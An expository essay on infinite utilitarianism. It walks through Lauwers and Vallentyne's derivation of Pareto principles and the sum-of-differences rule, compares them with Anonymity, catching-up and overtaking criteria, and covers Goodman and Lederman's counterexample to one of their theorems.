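# Lauwers and Vallentyne's "Infinite Utilitarianism: More Is Always Better" and its rivals

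## Why infinite worlds are hard to compare

In *Infinite Utilitarianism: More Is Always Better*, Lauwers and Vallentyne (2004) asked how utilitarianism and similar theories should rank outcomes that contain infinitely many people. They argued that if the same people exist in two outcomes, and the first is better for some of them and worse for none, then the first outcome is better, even when total welfare is infinite in both. They also used the principles behind this answer to derive a general rule, which compares the total gains in moving from one outcome to the other with the total losses.

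The problem belongs to ethics and to social choice theory, the study of how to combine many individuals' interests into a single ranking. It arises for any endless future, and perhaps for the actual universe. Askell notes in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics* (2018) that standard cosmology and current measurements are at least consistent with a spatially infinite universe containing infinitely many people.

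### Locations, worlds and totals

A *location* is whatever carries value in a theory. Locations are most obviously people, but they can also be moments of time or positions in a team. A *world* is a complete outcome, treated for ranking as a list of the value at each location. A theory is *finitely additive* if it ranks worlds with finitely many locations by the sum of their values. Total utilitarianism is the standard example, with people as the locations and welfare as the value. Lauwers and Vallentyne ask only how someone who already adds in finite cases should rank infinite worlds. They don't argue against egalitarians, who reject this kind of adding because they care how welfare is spread.

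Suppose two worlds contain the same infinitely many people, and everyone has 2 units of welfare in the first and 1 unit in the second. If we add up welfare one person at a time, the running totals are 2, 4, 6, ... in the first world and 1, 2, 3, ... in the second. Both eventually pass every finite number. Standard theories of summation have only one positive infinite value to assign to such sums. As Ord (2025) points out in *Evaluating the Infinite*, this forces all infinitely valuable things to be equal. Georg Cantor's theory of infinite sizes does not help, because the units of welfare in the two worlds can be matched one to one. So a utilitarian who looks only at totals has to call the two worlds equally good, even though everyone is better off in the first.

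Other worlds have no total. In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom (2011) considers a world where infinitely many locations have a positive value *k* and infinitely many others have −*k*. The total appears to be zero if we pair each good location with one bad one, but it grows without limit if we count two good locations for each bad one. Both procedures eventually count every location, so neither has a better claim to give the true sum.

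Lauwers and Vallentyne simplify the problem by assuming that the value at each location is finite and that the locations are countable, meaning they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out. They also assume that "at least as good as" is transitive, so if world A is at least as good as world B, and B is at least as good as world C, then A is at least as good as C. They do not assume that every pair of worlds can be ranked.

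### When an infinite sum exists

Some infinite worlds are easy to compare. If the people in one world have welfare 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, their total welfare is 1, whatever order we add the numbers in. In a second world, one person has welfare 0.9 and everybody else has 0, so the total is 0.9. The first world is better, and a finitely additive theory can imply this in the usual way, by comparing totals.

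Compare the series 1/2 − 1/3 + 1/4 − 1/5 + ... Added in that order, it settles at about 0.307. But its positive terms on their own add up to infinity, and so do its negative terms, which means that the answer depends on how one mixes them. Lauwers and Vallentyne take two positive terms and then one negative, three more positive terms and then the next negative, and so on:

(1/2 + 1/4) − 1/3 + (1/6 + 1/8 + 1/10) − 1/5 + ...

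Each batch of positive terms outweighs the negative term after it by enough that the total grows without limit, even though only the order of the numbers has changed. Mathematicians say that the first series, which sums to 1, converges *unconditionally*, and that 1/2 − 1/3 + 1/4 − ... converges only *conditionally*.

Whether this matters depends on what the locations are. Times have a natural order, from earlier to later, so if the values above fall on successive days, there is a case for adding them day by day and reporting 0.307. People have no such order. One could list them by birth date, but Askell thinks it quite implausible that birth order has moral significance, and an alphabetical list would be no better. For people, then, Lauwers and Vallentyne say that a finite sum exists only if every order of adding gives the same finite number. Worlds that fail this strict test have to be compared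 in some other way.

### Pareto, Anonymity and Permutation Invariance

The obvious alternative to comparing totals is to compare worlds location by location. *Weak Pareto* holds that if two worlds have the same locations, and every location has more value in the first, then the first is better. It ranks a world where everyone has 2 above one where everyone has 1 without using totals. *Strong Pareto* requires only that no location has less value in the first world and at least one has more. If one person in the world where everyone has 1 rises to 1.5 and nobody else changes, that is an improvement under Strong Pareto, but Weak Pareto doesn't rank the two worlds.

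Utilitarians also want to be impartial. One way to make this precise is *Anonymity*, the principle that rearranging a world's values among its locations leaves the world equally good. For example, it should not matter whether Ann has 7 and Bob has 5 or the other way round.

In a finite world Anonymity and Strong Pareto never collide. Rearranging leaves the total as it was, so if one location gains another must lose, and Pareto has nothing to say. In an infinite world a rearrangement can produce gains with no losses. Askell recounts an example by the economist Luc Van Liedekerke, with these two worlds:

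- 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...
- 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, ...

The two worlds differ only at the second location, where the lower world has 1 instead of 0, so Strong Pareto implies that the lower world is better. But we can also rearrange the upper world into the lower one by moving its second 1 one place to the left, every later 1 two places to the left, and every 0 two places to the right. Anonymity therefore implies that the two worlds are equally good, which contradicts the ranking from Strong Pareto.

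A weaker form of impartiality, *Permutation Invariance*, is still available. It holds that rearranging two worlds in the same way leaves their ranking unchanged. If U is better than V, and Ann and Bob swap places in both, the rearranged U is still better than the rearranged V. This implies nothing about how U compares with a rearranged copy of itself, which was the comparison that caused the trouble. In *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, Goodman and Lederman (2024) defend the principle as a real kind of impartiality, using the example of a ranking on which one world is better than another only when Strong Pareto implies that it is. This ranking gives no individual or group special consideration and satisfies Permutation Invariance, yet it violates Anonymity in cases like Van Liedekerke's.

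Another option is to apply Anonymity only to rearrangements involving finitely many locations. This weaker version is also compatible with Strong Pareto. Goodman and Lederman find it too permissive as an account of impartiality, because it allows rankings that depend on the order of generations.

### The infinite soccer team

Only one location gains in Van Liedekerke's example, so a defender of Anonymity could give up Strong Pareto and keep Weak Pareto. A case from Hamkins and Montero's *With infinite utility, more needn't be better* (2000) rules out that response. In Lauwers and Vallentyne's description of it, a soccer team has infinitely many players, all on the field at once and each equally good at every position. For every integer *k*, there is one player with talent *k*. A trainer offers to raise each player's talent by one unit.

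| Player | ... | a₋₂ | a₋₁ | a₀ | a₁ | a₂ | ... |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | ... | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | ... |
| After training | ... | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | ... |

The coach can't use totals to decide whether to hire the trainer, because the talents add up to infinity on one side of zero and to minus infinity on the other. If the players are the locations, the trained team is better by Weak Pareto, because every player has improved. Hamkins and Montero hold that the training achieves nothing. Exactly one player has talent 5 before the training, and exactly one has it afterwards (the one who used to have 4). The same is true of every other level, so a list of the team's talents without names would not change.

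Their general principle, *Isomorphism*, is that a world is exactly as good as any isomorphic copy, meaning any world with the same pattern of value over its locations. They argue that the pattern matters, not which particular locations fill it. Where locations have no order, any one-to-one matching that preserves values makes two worlds isomorphic, so Isomorphism implies Anonymity. Where locations do have an order, the matching must also preserve that order. This stops Isomorphism from applying in some cases, but it still applies here because sliding every talent one place along the line doesn't change the order.

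In the companion paper *Utilitarianism in Infinite Worlds*, Hamkins and Montero (2000) similarly remark that, in the infinite case they have in mind, extra money makes you neither poorer nor richer.

Lauwers and Vallentyne begin their reply by asking what the locations of value are, drawing on Mulgan's *Transcending the infinite utility debate* (2002). Suppose that each player improves by one unit and then takes over the position of the player who used to be one unit better. Every position now has the same talent as before. Lauwers and Vallentyne agree with Hamkins and Montero that this team is no better. They can agree because they think the locations of value in a team are its positions, and no position has gained, so Weak Pareto does not apply.

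Getting the locations right clears up the confusion in the first version of the story, but the conflict remains in another version. Here the players stay where they are, and talent rises by one unit at every position. Weak Pareto over positions implies that the team is now better, while Isomorphism still implies that it is equally good (assuming that no position is marked out as the centre).

The scout's argument seems weaker when Askell retells the case with people and their welfare in place of players and their talent. A list of welfare levels without names would again look the same before and after, but every person on it now has a better life, and it is harder to believe that nothing good has happened. She reports that most theorists keep Pareto and give up Anonymity because they cannot accept that adding value at some basic locations and removing it from none fails to improve a world.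 Their shared intuition does not refute Hamkins and Montero, who can answer that intuitions about adding value come from finite cases. Lauwers and Vallentyne instead offer an argument based on Zero Independence, the principle that adding the same world to both sides of a comparison leaves the ranking unchanged.

### People and times can disagree

Pareto over people and Pareto over times can rank the same two worlds in opposite orders, so settling on Pareto is not enough to compare them. Cain (1995) discovered this in *Infinite Utility*, and Jonsson (2021), in *Infinite Utility*, gives a version that fits in a small table. One person is born in each period and lives for two periods, a bad one followed by a better one.

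| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Later | Whole life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | −2 | 4 | | | | 2 |
| Person 2 | | −8 | 16 | | | 8 |
| Person 3 | | | −32 | 64 | | 32 |
| Person 4 | | | | −128 | 256 | 128 |
| All people | −2 | −4 | −16 | −64 | ... | |

Each row shows a life worth living, but each column shows a bad period, because each person's good years coincide with the next person's still worse first years. Compared with a world where the same people live at the same times and welfare is always 0, Jonsson's world is better according to Pareto over people but worse according to Pareto over times.

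This would not happen in a finite version. If births stopped after the third person, the lives would add up to 2 + 8 + 32 = 42, and the periods would add up to −2 − 4 − 16 + 64 = 42. The totals match because the last person's good period has no suffering to offset it. If births go on for ever, there is no last person and so no such period.

In Cain's own first example, immortal people are spread through infinite space, and a sphere grows by a foot a year. Everyone inside the sphere suffers and everyone outside is happy. At any moment infinitely many people are happy and only finitely many suffer, yet each person is happy for at most a finite time and then suffers forever. Cain thought it clear that one should prefer the reverse, with the suffering outside. In case anyone blamed the result on immortality, he added a world where people live for eighty years and one month and the population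 triples every month. If everyone is free of headaches for the first month of life and has one for the rest of it, each life scores −959 on his scale, though at any time the people without headaches outnumber the others by at least two to one.

The conflict can arise even when nobody suffers. In one of Askell's examples, the same people will exist whatever we do. One policy places three of them in each generation, with 1 unit of wellbeing each, and the other places one in each generation, with 2 units. The first policy gives every generation a higher total (3 units instead of 2) but leaves every person with less.

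So a Pareto principle is incomplete until we specify its locations of value. Lauwers and Vallentyne intend theirs for whatever the *basic* locations turn out to be, and remark that in moral theory people are the most natural choice. Cain's cases support that choice, since few readers will want to call a world bad if everyone in it has a good life. But Jonsson notes a near consensus that individuals, unlike times, have no natural order, so anyone who chooses people also gives up the order that would have determined how to add up the value.

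### The problem before 2004

According to Vallentyne's 2001 entry *Infinity in ethics* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists discovered the puzzle first and philosophers then discovered it twice. Frank Ramsey encountered it in 1928, when he asked how much a society should save if the future has no end. In 1965 two growth economists, Hiroshi Atsumi and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, proposed comparing endless streams of welfare by their running totals, the idea behind the catching-up and overtaking rules. The philosopher Krister Segerberg discovered the problem independently in 1976. He imagined a firm that lasts forever and cares only about profit, and observed that a policy earning 1 a year and a policy earning 1,000,000 a year have the same infinite sum. Mark Nelson rediscovered the problem in 1991 with two acts, one yielding twice as much utility every minute as the other,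 and concluded that a utilitarian had no basis for choosing between them. Vallentyne answered in 1993 that an act produces more utility if its running total is ahead from some time onwards, a principle that Cain attacked two years later. In 1997 Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed a family of principles for locations of any kind, starting from one that contains Weak Pareto as a special case. Hamkins and Montero criticized that family in two papers in 2000. In the first, they argued that one of its most inclusive members contradicts the idea that adding utility makes a world better. In the second, they attacked the starting principle, and Lauwers and Vallentyne set out to answer that attack.

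## Lauwers and Vallentyne's argument and the rule it yields

Hamkins and Montero reject Weak Pareto, so an argument that simply assumed it would not move them. Lauwers and Vallentyne instead derive it from four premises, and Hamkins and Montero already accept all but the last:

- *Transitivity*: the relation "at least as good as" is transitive.
- *Sum*: if two worlds both have finite totals, the first is at least as good as the second exactly when its total is at least as great.
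- *Loose Pareto*: if two worlds have the same locations and no location has less value in the first, the first is at least as good.
- *Zero Independence*: if U, V and W have the same locations, then U is at least as good as V exactly when U + W is at least as good as V + W.

Addition and subtraction work location by location. If U has 4 at every location and V has 3, then U + V has 7 everywhere and U − V has 1 everywhere. The *zero world* has the same locations, with 0 at each.

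Loose Pareto implies only that one world is at least as good as another, never that it is better. Someone who thinks the soccer trainer achieves nothing can therefore accept Loose Pareto.

### Deriving Strong Pareto

Suppose an infinite team of beginners, B, has talent 0 at every position. A trainer improves the player at one position, b₀, by one unit, which gives team B′. Later the trainer improves everyone else by one unit, which gives B″.

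| Team | Talent at b₀ | Talent at every other position | Total talent |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B′ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B″ | 1 | 1 | infinite |

B′ has a total of 1 and B has a total of 0, so B′ is better by Sum. No position is worse in B″ than in B′, so B″ is at least as good by Loose Pareto. B″ is therefore better than B by Transitivity.

Hamkins and Montero can accept this result, because B and B″ have different patterns of talent and Isomorphism does not apply to them. Sum does not apply to their own soccer team, A, because its talents have no total. But Zero Independence extends the result to A. Adding A to B gives A, since B is 0 everywhere, and adding A to B″ gives the trained team A′. Since B″ is better than B, A′ must be better than A, which contradicts Isomorphism.

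The same steps work for any two worlds to which Strong Pareto applies. Suppose U is nowhere worse than V and is better by some amount *d* at one location. A world with *d* at that location and 0 everywhere else has a total of *d*, so Sum implies that it is better than the zero world. Loose Pareto implies that U − V is at least as good as that world, so U − V is also better than the zero world. Adding V to both sides shows that U is better than V.

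### The case for Zero Independence

Under Zero Independence, the ranking of two worlds depends only on the differences between them at each location. Lauwers and Vallentyne argue that additive theories already work this way in finite cases. Suppose Ann has 7 and Bob has 5 in one world, while Ann has 4 and Bob has 6 in another. A utilitarian can rank the first world higher by comparing the totals, 12 and 10, but the differences are enough, since Ann is better off by 3 in the first world and Bob is worse off by only 1.

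Lauwers and Vallentyne also put the point in terms of zero points. If a location has 10 in U and 5 in V, and we set its zero point 3 units higher, the figures become 7 and 2. Zero Independence implies that such changes make no difference to how U and V rank, even if we shift the zero by a different amount at each location. If value has no natural zero, this is hard to dispute, because any choice of zero is arbitrary. If there is a natural zero, such as a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, they think an additive theorist should still ignore it when ranking worlds with the same locations, since the gains and losses are the same wherever it lies.

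People who care about how welfare is distributed will reject Zero Independence. In Askell's two-person example, one change takes their welfare from 0 and 100 to 1 and 99, and another takes it from 50 and 51 to 51 and 50. An egalitarian may welcome the first change and be indifferent to the second. Zero Independence requires the same judgment of both, because adding 50 to the first person's welfare and subtracting 49 from the second's turns the first comparison into the second. This is not an objection to Lauwers and Vallentyne, because they address only people who already rank outcomes by adding up welfare.

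A utilitarian who prefers Anonymity is a more serious opponent. Lauwers and Vallentyne concede that their claim "can be consistently denied". Someone could do so by comparing worlds only by their totals, and calling any two worlds equally good if their totals are both plus infinity or both minus infinity. Among worlds that have a total, finite or infinite, this view satisfies Transitivity, Sum, Loose Pareto and Anonymity. It violates Zero Independence, because adding one unit at b₀ improves a world where every other position has 0 but makes no difference where every other position has 1.

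That seems a strange thing for an additive theorist to believe. The defender of Anonymity can reply that giving it up is strange too, since additive theories satisfy both Anonymity and Weak Pareto in every finite world, as Lauwers and Vallentyne say in their abstract. Finite cases alone therefore can't settle the dispute. Additive theorists still have a reason to side with Zero Independence. Egalitarian theories usually satisfy Anonymity as well, whereas ignoring everyone's starting level is distinctive of additive theories. Hervé Moulin used Zero Independence to characterize finite utilitarianism.

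Anonymity can also support a fully developed theory. In *Exploring infinite population utilitarianism under strong anonymity*, Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber propose a utilitarian criterion that satisfies Anonymity. They show that the criterion leads to an efficient and sustainable stream of well-being in Ramsey's problem of how much to save. They adopt Anonymity because there is no natural way to match people one to one across policies that change the size of each generation. This reason is weaker in the comparisons that Lauwers and Vallentyne consider, because the same locations exist in both worlds.

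Whether a defender of Anonymity must also give up Weak Pareto depends on which levels of welfare are possible. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, show that a numerical score for worlds can satisfy both principles exactly when the possible levels contain no subset ordered like the positive and negative integers. The talents in the infinite soccer team form such a set. If the only possible levels are 0, 1, 2 and so on, we can score each world by its lowest level, which rises whenever everyone gains and stays the same under any rearrangement. But this score is the same for B and B′, so it doesn't help a utilitarian who accepts Sum.

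### The sum-of-differences rule

The four premises imply more than Strong Pareto. To compare U with V, let G be the sum of all the positive differences in U − V, and let L be the sum of all the negative ones, counted as a positive number. G is then the total gain in moving from V to U, and L is the total loss. The *sum-of-differences rule* has four cases:

- If G and L are both finite, U is better if G is greater, V is better if L is greater, and the worlds are equally good if G and L are equal.
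- If G is infinite and L is finite, U is better.
- If L is infinite and G is finite, V is better.
- If G and L are both infinite, the rule gives no verdict.

When G and L are both finite, U − V has the finite total G − L. We can then use Sum to rank U − V against the zero world, and by Zero Independence U ranks against V in the same way. When only G is infinite, we can choose finitely many gains that together exceed L and replace all the other gains in U − V with 0. The resulting world has a positive finite total, so by Sum it is better than the zero world. By Loose Pareto, U − V is at least as good as that world, so it is also better than the zero world. It follows by Zero Independence that U is better than V.

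This lets the rule rank worlds that Strong Pareto leaves unranked. In one of Askell's examples, infinitely many people have 2 in the first world and 0 in the second, while one person has 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Strong Pareto can't rank these worlds because that one person is better off in the second. The sum-of-differences rule ranks the first world higher, since its gains are infinite and its only loss is 1.

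Lauwers and Vallentyne use another example to show that the rule can also find two worlds with infinite totals equally good:

| Location | l₁ | l₂ | l₃ | l₄ | l₅ | ... |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | −1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | ... |
| X′ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ... |
| X″ | 0 | 3/2 | 5/4 | 9/8 | 17/16 | ... |

Neither X′ nor X″ has a finite total, so Sum does not compare them. Subtracting X′ from X″ leaves X, which has a loss of 1 and gains of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1. X′ and X″ are therefore equally good.

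The "better than" half of the rule is equivalent to Strengthened Basic Idea One (SBI1), a principle that Vallentyne and Kagan proposed in 1997. Under SBI1, we compare the two worlds' totals over finite sets of locations. U is better than V if, whichever finite set we start with, we can add finitely many locations so that U's total then stays ahead of V's by at least some fixed amount *k*, no matter which further locations we add.

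The fixed amount matters when a lead shrinks towards zero. X′ is ahead of X″ by 1 at l₁ and then behind by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. It stays ahead over every finite set that includes l₁, but its lead falls below any fixed *k*, so SBI1 does not imply that X′ is better.

To see why SBI1 agrees with the rule, suppose that L is infinite. However far ahead U is over a finite set of locations, adding enough of the locations where it does worse will put it behind. So U can satisfy SBI1 only if L is finite and G exceeds L. Lauwers and Vallentyne recommend replacing SBI1 with their simpler formulation. Once they add the clause about equally good worlds, this formulation is also equivalent to a weakened version of the economists' catching-up criterion.

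### Unranked or incomparable?

Lauwers and Vallentyne call two worlds a *double infinity pair* if the gains and the losses between them are both infinite. For example, suppose one world has a value of 1 at every location and another has values of 2, 0, 2, 0, and so on. Moving from the first to the second raises the value by 1 at infinitely many locations and lowers it by 1 at infinitely many others. If the locations have no natural order, the balance depends on how we match gains with losses, as in Bostrom's example.

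The rule does not rank double infinity pairs because the four premises do not determine how to rank them. Lauwers and Vallentyne prove that, for any such pair, some complete rankings that satisfy the premises put U above V and others put V above U. These rankings depend on an arbitrary numbering of the locations. The premises still restrict which verdicts one can add, since any additions must respect Transitivity.

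This leaves the worlds unranked. Lauwers and Vallentyne hold the stronger view that double infinity pairs are incomparable if their locations have no natural order. If so, there is no missing principle to look for, and any rule that ranks such a pair is mistaken.

Lauwers and Vallentyne show that this view would follow from one more premise, about moving value between locations, rather than arguing for the view directly. Moving value around an infinite world can make it worse. Suppose every location on an endless line has 1, and the unit at each location from some point onwards is moved to the next location. The location at that point ends up with 0, and no other location gains. So they consider only a *restricted transfer*, which moves value from a location with a positive amount to one with a negative amount and pushes neither past zero. Changing −1 and 3 to 0 and 2 qualifies, but changing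 them to 1 and 1 does not. Each restricted transfer brings both locations closer to zero, so no later one can reverse it.

Their principle, *Restricted Transfers*, holds that if U is better than V, and restricted transfers (possibly infinitely many) turn U into U*, then U* is also better than V. It applies only if locations have no natural order. Lauwers and Vallentyne present a theorem on which exactly one ranking satisfies this principle and the other four premises: the sum-of-differences rule, with every double infinity pair incomparable. (It is Theorem 6 in the authors' version of the paper, and Goodman and Lederman cite it as Theorem 5.)

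The theorem is false. Goodman and Lederman give a counterexample in which A is an infinite set of locations and infinitely many other locations lie outside it:

| World | On A | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | −2 |
| b | 1 | −2 |
| c | 0 | 0 |
| c − b | −1 | 2 |

World a is better than b by Strong Pareto. If we pair each location in A with one outside it and transfer 2 units within each pair, a becomes c, so Restricted Transfers implies that c is better than b. But c and b are a double infinity pair, as the last row shows, and the theorem was supposed to show that such pairs are incomparable. The error is in the proof that the rule satisfies Restricted Transfers. The principle is about transfers within U, but Lauwers and Vallentyne considered transfers within the differences U − V.

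No other ranking could satisfy all five premises either. Since c is better than b, Zero Independence implies that c − b is better than the zero world. We can then have each location outside A give 1 unit to each of two locations in A, so that one location in A receives nothing and stays at −1 while every other location ends up with 0. Restricted Transfers implies that the resulting world is better than the zero world, but Sum implies that it is worse, because its total is −1.

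Askell had already noticed that transfers from one person to several others cause trouble, so she let each person give to at most one other. A contradiction still follows if we change the numbers. Let world b have 1 on A and −1 elsewhere, and let world a be the same except that one of the −1s is 0. World a is better than b, and one-to-one transfers turn a into the zero world, so the zero world is better than b. By Zero Independence, the world with −1 on A and 1 elsewhere is then better than the zero world. But one-to-one transfers can turn that world into one with a single −1 and 0 everywhere else, which is worse than the zero world.

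Goodman and Lederman repair the principle by limiting it to comparisons with the zero world: if U is better than the zero world, and restricted transfers turn U into U*, then U* is better than the zero world. The uniqueness theorem is true with this change. Suppose U is better than V and the two form a double infinity pair. Then U − V is better than the zero world. Restricted transfers can cancel everything in U − V except one loss, and the result would have to be better than the zero world even though its total is negative.

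The repaired theorem is sound, but it gives little independent reason to believe that double infinity pairs are incomparable. Goodman and Lederman see no way to motivate the corrected principle apart from the rule itself, because it seems to restate the idea that a world is at least as good only if its gains outweigh its losses. Lauwers and Vallentyne called the original principle plausible but left its defence for another occasion. Askell finds that transfer principles lack independent motivation, and objects that they give the zero point a special role that is hard to reconcile with Zero Independence. The second objection is weaker against the corrected principle, because there we can take the values in U to be differences between two worlds, so that zero means a location is equally well off in both.

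### An argument from impartiality

Goodman and Lederman have a better argument for incomparability, which uses neither transfers nor Zero Independence. They assume Strong Pareto, Permutation Invariance and a principle they call *Quasi-Independence*. Suppose U is at least as good as V, and we mix each with the same third world in the same proportion, by taking a weighted average of the values at each location. Under Quasi-Independence, the mixture containing U is then at least as good as the mixture containing V.

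Lauwers and Vallentyne's theorem covers worlds that each contain only finitely many different levels of welfare. Whenever a transitive ranking that satisfies the three principles ranks one of these worlds at least as good as another, the sum-of-differences rule does too. Such a ranking therefore cannot rank a pair that the rule leaves unranked.

The worlds 2, 0, 2, 0, ... and 1, 1, 1, 1, ... illustrate the main idea of the proof. Suppose that the alternating world is at least as good. We split the locations with 0 into two infinite groups, making three infinite groups in all, and rearrange the alternating world so that its 2s fall on each group in turn. The same rearrangements leave the world of 1s unchanged, so by Permutation Invariance all three versions are at least as good as it is. We then average the three versions. Each location has 2 in one version and 0 in the other two, so its average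 is 2/3. By Quasi-Independence, a world with 2/3 everywhere would be at least as good as a world with 1 everywhere, which contradicts Strong Pareto. If instead the world of 1s is at least as good, we can split the locations with 2 into two infinite groups and get an average of 4/3, which leads to a similar contradiction. The two worlds are therefore incomparable.

The argument depends heavily on impartiality. It does not apply to the complete rankings that satisfy Lauwers and Vallentyne's four premises, because those rankings violate Permutation Invariance. The abstract for a 2026 talk by Lederman, circulated by Pivato (2026) in *Online Social Choice and Welfare Seminar*, describes the result as a characterization of the common core of prominent utilitarian rankings and calls the third principle Pointwise Independence.

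The theorem holds even without Quasi-Independence if the only possible levels are 0 and 1, but not if there is a third level. Goodman and Lederman consider a world with 2 on an infinite set A and 0 elsewhere, and another with 0 on A and 1 elsewhere. Moving from the second world to the first brings infinitely many gains of 2 and infinitely many losses of 1. A ranking can place the first world above the second, and do the same for every rearranged copy of the pair, without violating Transitivity, Strong Pareto or Permutation Invariance.

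The theorem also fails if worlds can contain infinitely many levels. Suppose that infinitely many people gain 1 each, while infinitely many others lose 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The gains and the losses both add up to infinity, so the sum-of-differences rule gives no verdict. But only finitely many losses exceed any given positive size, while every gain is 1. Goodman and Lederman construct a ranking that counts such changes as improvements, agrees with the rule wherever the rule gives a verdict, and satisfies all three of their principles. They leave open whether any ranking of worlds with infinitely many levels includes all the others that satisfy the principles.

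## Rival rules that rank more worlds

The sum-of-differences rule doesn't rank some pairs of worlds that look easy to compare. In an example from Bostrom, a man lives forever. In one world he has 3 units of welfare on odd days and 2 on even days, and in another he has 4 on odd days and 0 on even days. Most people would choose the first life, which averages 2.5 a day instead of 2. But it is worse by 1 on infinitely many days and better by 2 on infinitely many others, so the two worlds form a double infinity pair. Several rival rules can rank them, most of them by using the order of the days.

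### Catching-up and overtaking

The economists' rules compare two worlds, U and V, by partial sums. We number the locations, subtract V's value from U's at each one, and keep a running total of the differences in that order.

- *Catching-up*: U is at least as good as V if, from some location onwards, the partial sums never fall below 0.
- *Overtaking*: U is better than V if, from some location onwards, the partial sums are always above 0. The worlds are equally good if, from some location onwards, the partial sums are always exactly 0.

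Goodman and Lederman use these definitions, and they warn that other authors use the names differently. Lauwers and Vallentyne define catching-up by the lower limit of the partial sums, which allows the sums to stay below 0 as long as they approach it. If the differences are −1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the partial sums are −1, −1/2, −1/4, −1/8 and so on. U never catches up, so V is better on Goodman and Lederman's definition. On Lauwers and Vallentyne's definition the worlds are equally good, as they are under the sum-of-differences rule.

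Catching-up ranks some worlds that overtaking does not. Asheim, Kamaga and Zuber (2022), in *Infinite Population Utilitarian Criteria*, compare 1, 0, 1, 0, ... with 0, 1, 0, 1, .... Subtracting the second world from the first gives 1, −1, 1, −1, ..., with partial sums 1, 0, 1, 0, .... These sums never fall below 0, while those for the reverse subtraction keep returning to −1, so the first world is better according to catching-up. Overtaking does not rank the two worlds, because the partial sums never settle above 0 or at 0.

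For Bostrom's immortal, the partial sums are −1, 1, 0, 2, 1, 3, 2, 4, .... From the fourth day onwards they stay above 0, so both rules rank the life of 3s and 2s higher. The verdict depends on taking the days in order. Suppose we list three odd days, then one even day, then the next three odd days, and so on:

| Day | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 4 | ... |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
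| U | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | ... |
| V | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | ... |
| U − V | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 | ... |
| Partial sum | −1 | −2 | −3 | −1 | −2 | −3 | −4 | −2 | ... |

The new list still includes every day, with the same welfare as before. But each group of four days now lowers the partial sum by 1, so V ranks higher. Nobody has a reason to list days this way, but if the locations are people, there is no reason to prefer the original list either.

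Lauwers and Vallentyne reject the idea that one favourable list is enough to rank one world above another, because it can make each of two worlds better than the other. For example, listing a world's values as 1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, ... makes it better than the zero world, but listing the same values as −1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1, ... makes it worse. They therefore accept catching-up for people only when it holds under every possible list.

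They prove that this weakened version is equivalent to the sum-of-differences rule. If total gains or total losses are finite, the order of addition doesn't affect the limit of the partial sums. If both are infinite, we can always construct an unfavourable list. We start with enough losses to bring the partial sum below −1, add one gain, then enough losses to bring it below −1 again, and continue so that every location is eventually listed. So no double infinity pair passes the test. Where locations have a natural order, Lauwers and Vallentyne require the condition to hold only for lists that follow that order, which allows the ordinary verdict about the immortal's days.

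### Using the natural order

Catching-up requires a first location from which to start adding. Bostrom removes that starting point by giving the immortal an endless past as well as an endless future, with the same alternating days. By any given day, the immortal has already had infinite welfare in both worlds, so we cannot compare his totals up to that day.

Vallentyne and Kagan proposed a principle for such cases, SBI2. Like their SBI1, it compares totals over growing collections of locations, but it considers only unbroken regions, such as runs of consecutive days. In Bostrom's simplified wording, U is better than V if, whichever bounded region we start with, we can expand it to a bounded region where U has the higher total, and U still has the higher total however much further we expand it. Any run of four or more days contains more welfare in the world of 3s and 2s, so that world is better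 under SBI2. SBI1 does not rank the two worlds, because it also considers expansions that add a thousand odd days and no even ones.

Bostrom's main objection is that SBI2 applies only where the locations have a natural order, and people do not have one. People live at times and places that have an order, but it doesn't follow that a theory about people may use it. Classical utilitarians deny that where someone lives has any basic moral importance. Goodman and Lederman add that even dates of birth do not put people in a single sequence if infinitely many people can live in the same generation.

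He also objects that SBI2 leaves many pairs unranked. In one of his examples, the locations form an endless row with a beginning, followed by an endless row with an end:

| World | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| U | 2, 2, 2, 2, ... | ..., 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| V | 1, 1, 1, 1, ... | ..., 1, 2, 1, 1 |

U is better by 1 at infinitely many locations and worse by 1 at only one. But if we start from that one location, no bounded region reaches back to the first row, so SBI2 gives no verdict. The sum-of-differences rule ranks U higher, since its gains are infinite and its loss is 1. Relying on order can therefore cost verdicts as well as add them. (Bostrom's remaining complaint, that a mere ranking doesn't tell us how to choose under uncertainty, applies to all the rules so far.)

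His Hotel Hilbert example is meant to bring out the moral cost of using order. The hotel has infinitely many rooms with one guest in each, and we treat the rooms as the locations:

| Room | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | ... |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ... |
| V | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ... |

SBI2 ranks U above V. Both worlds have infinitely many happy guests and infinitely many guests at 0, so the guests in V could produce U just by swapping rooms. SBI2 would then count the swap as an improvement even though nobody is better off. Bostrom thinks that using SBI1 instead would ease this conflict, but this would leave the two worlds unranked.

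Comparing room by room gives a different result. The differences are 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, ..., so no room is worse in U and infinitely many are better. Over any finite set that includes room 2, U's total is higher by at least 1, and adding more rooms cannot reduce that difference. U is therefore better under both SBI1 and Strong Pareto, whatever order the rooms are in.

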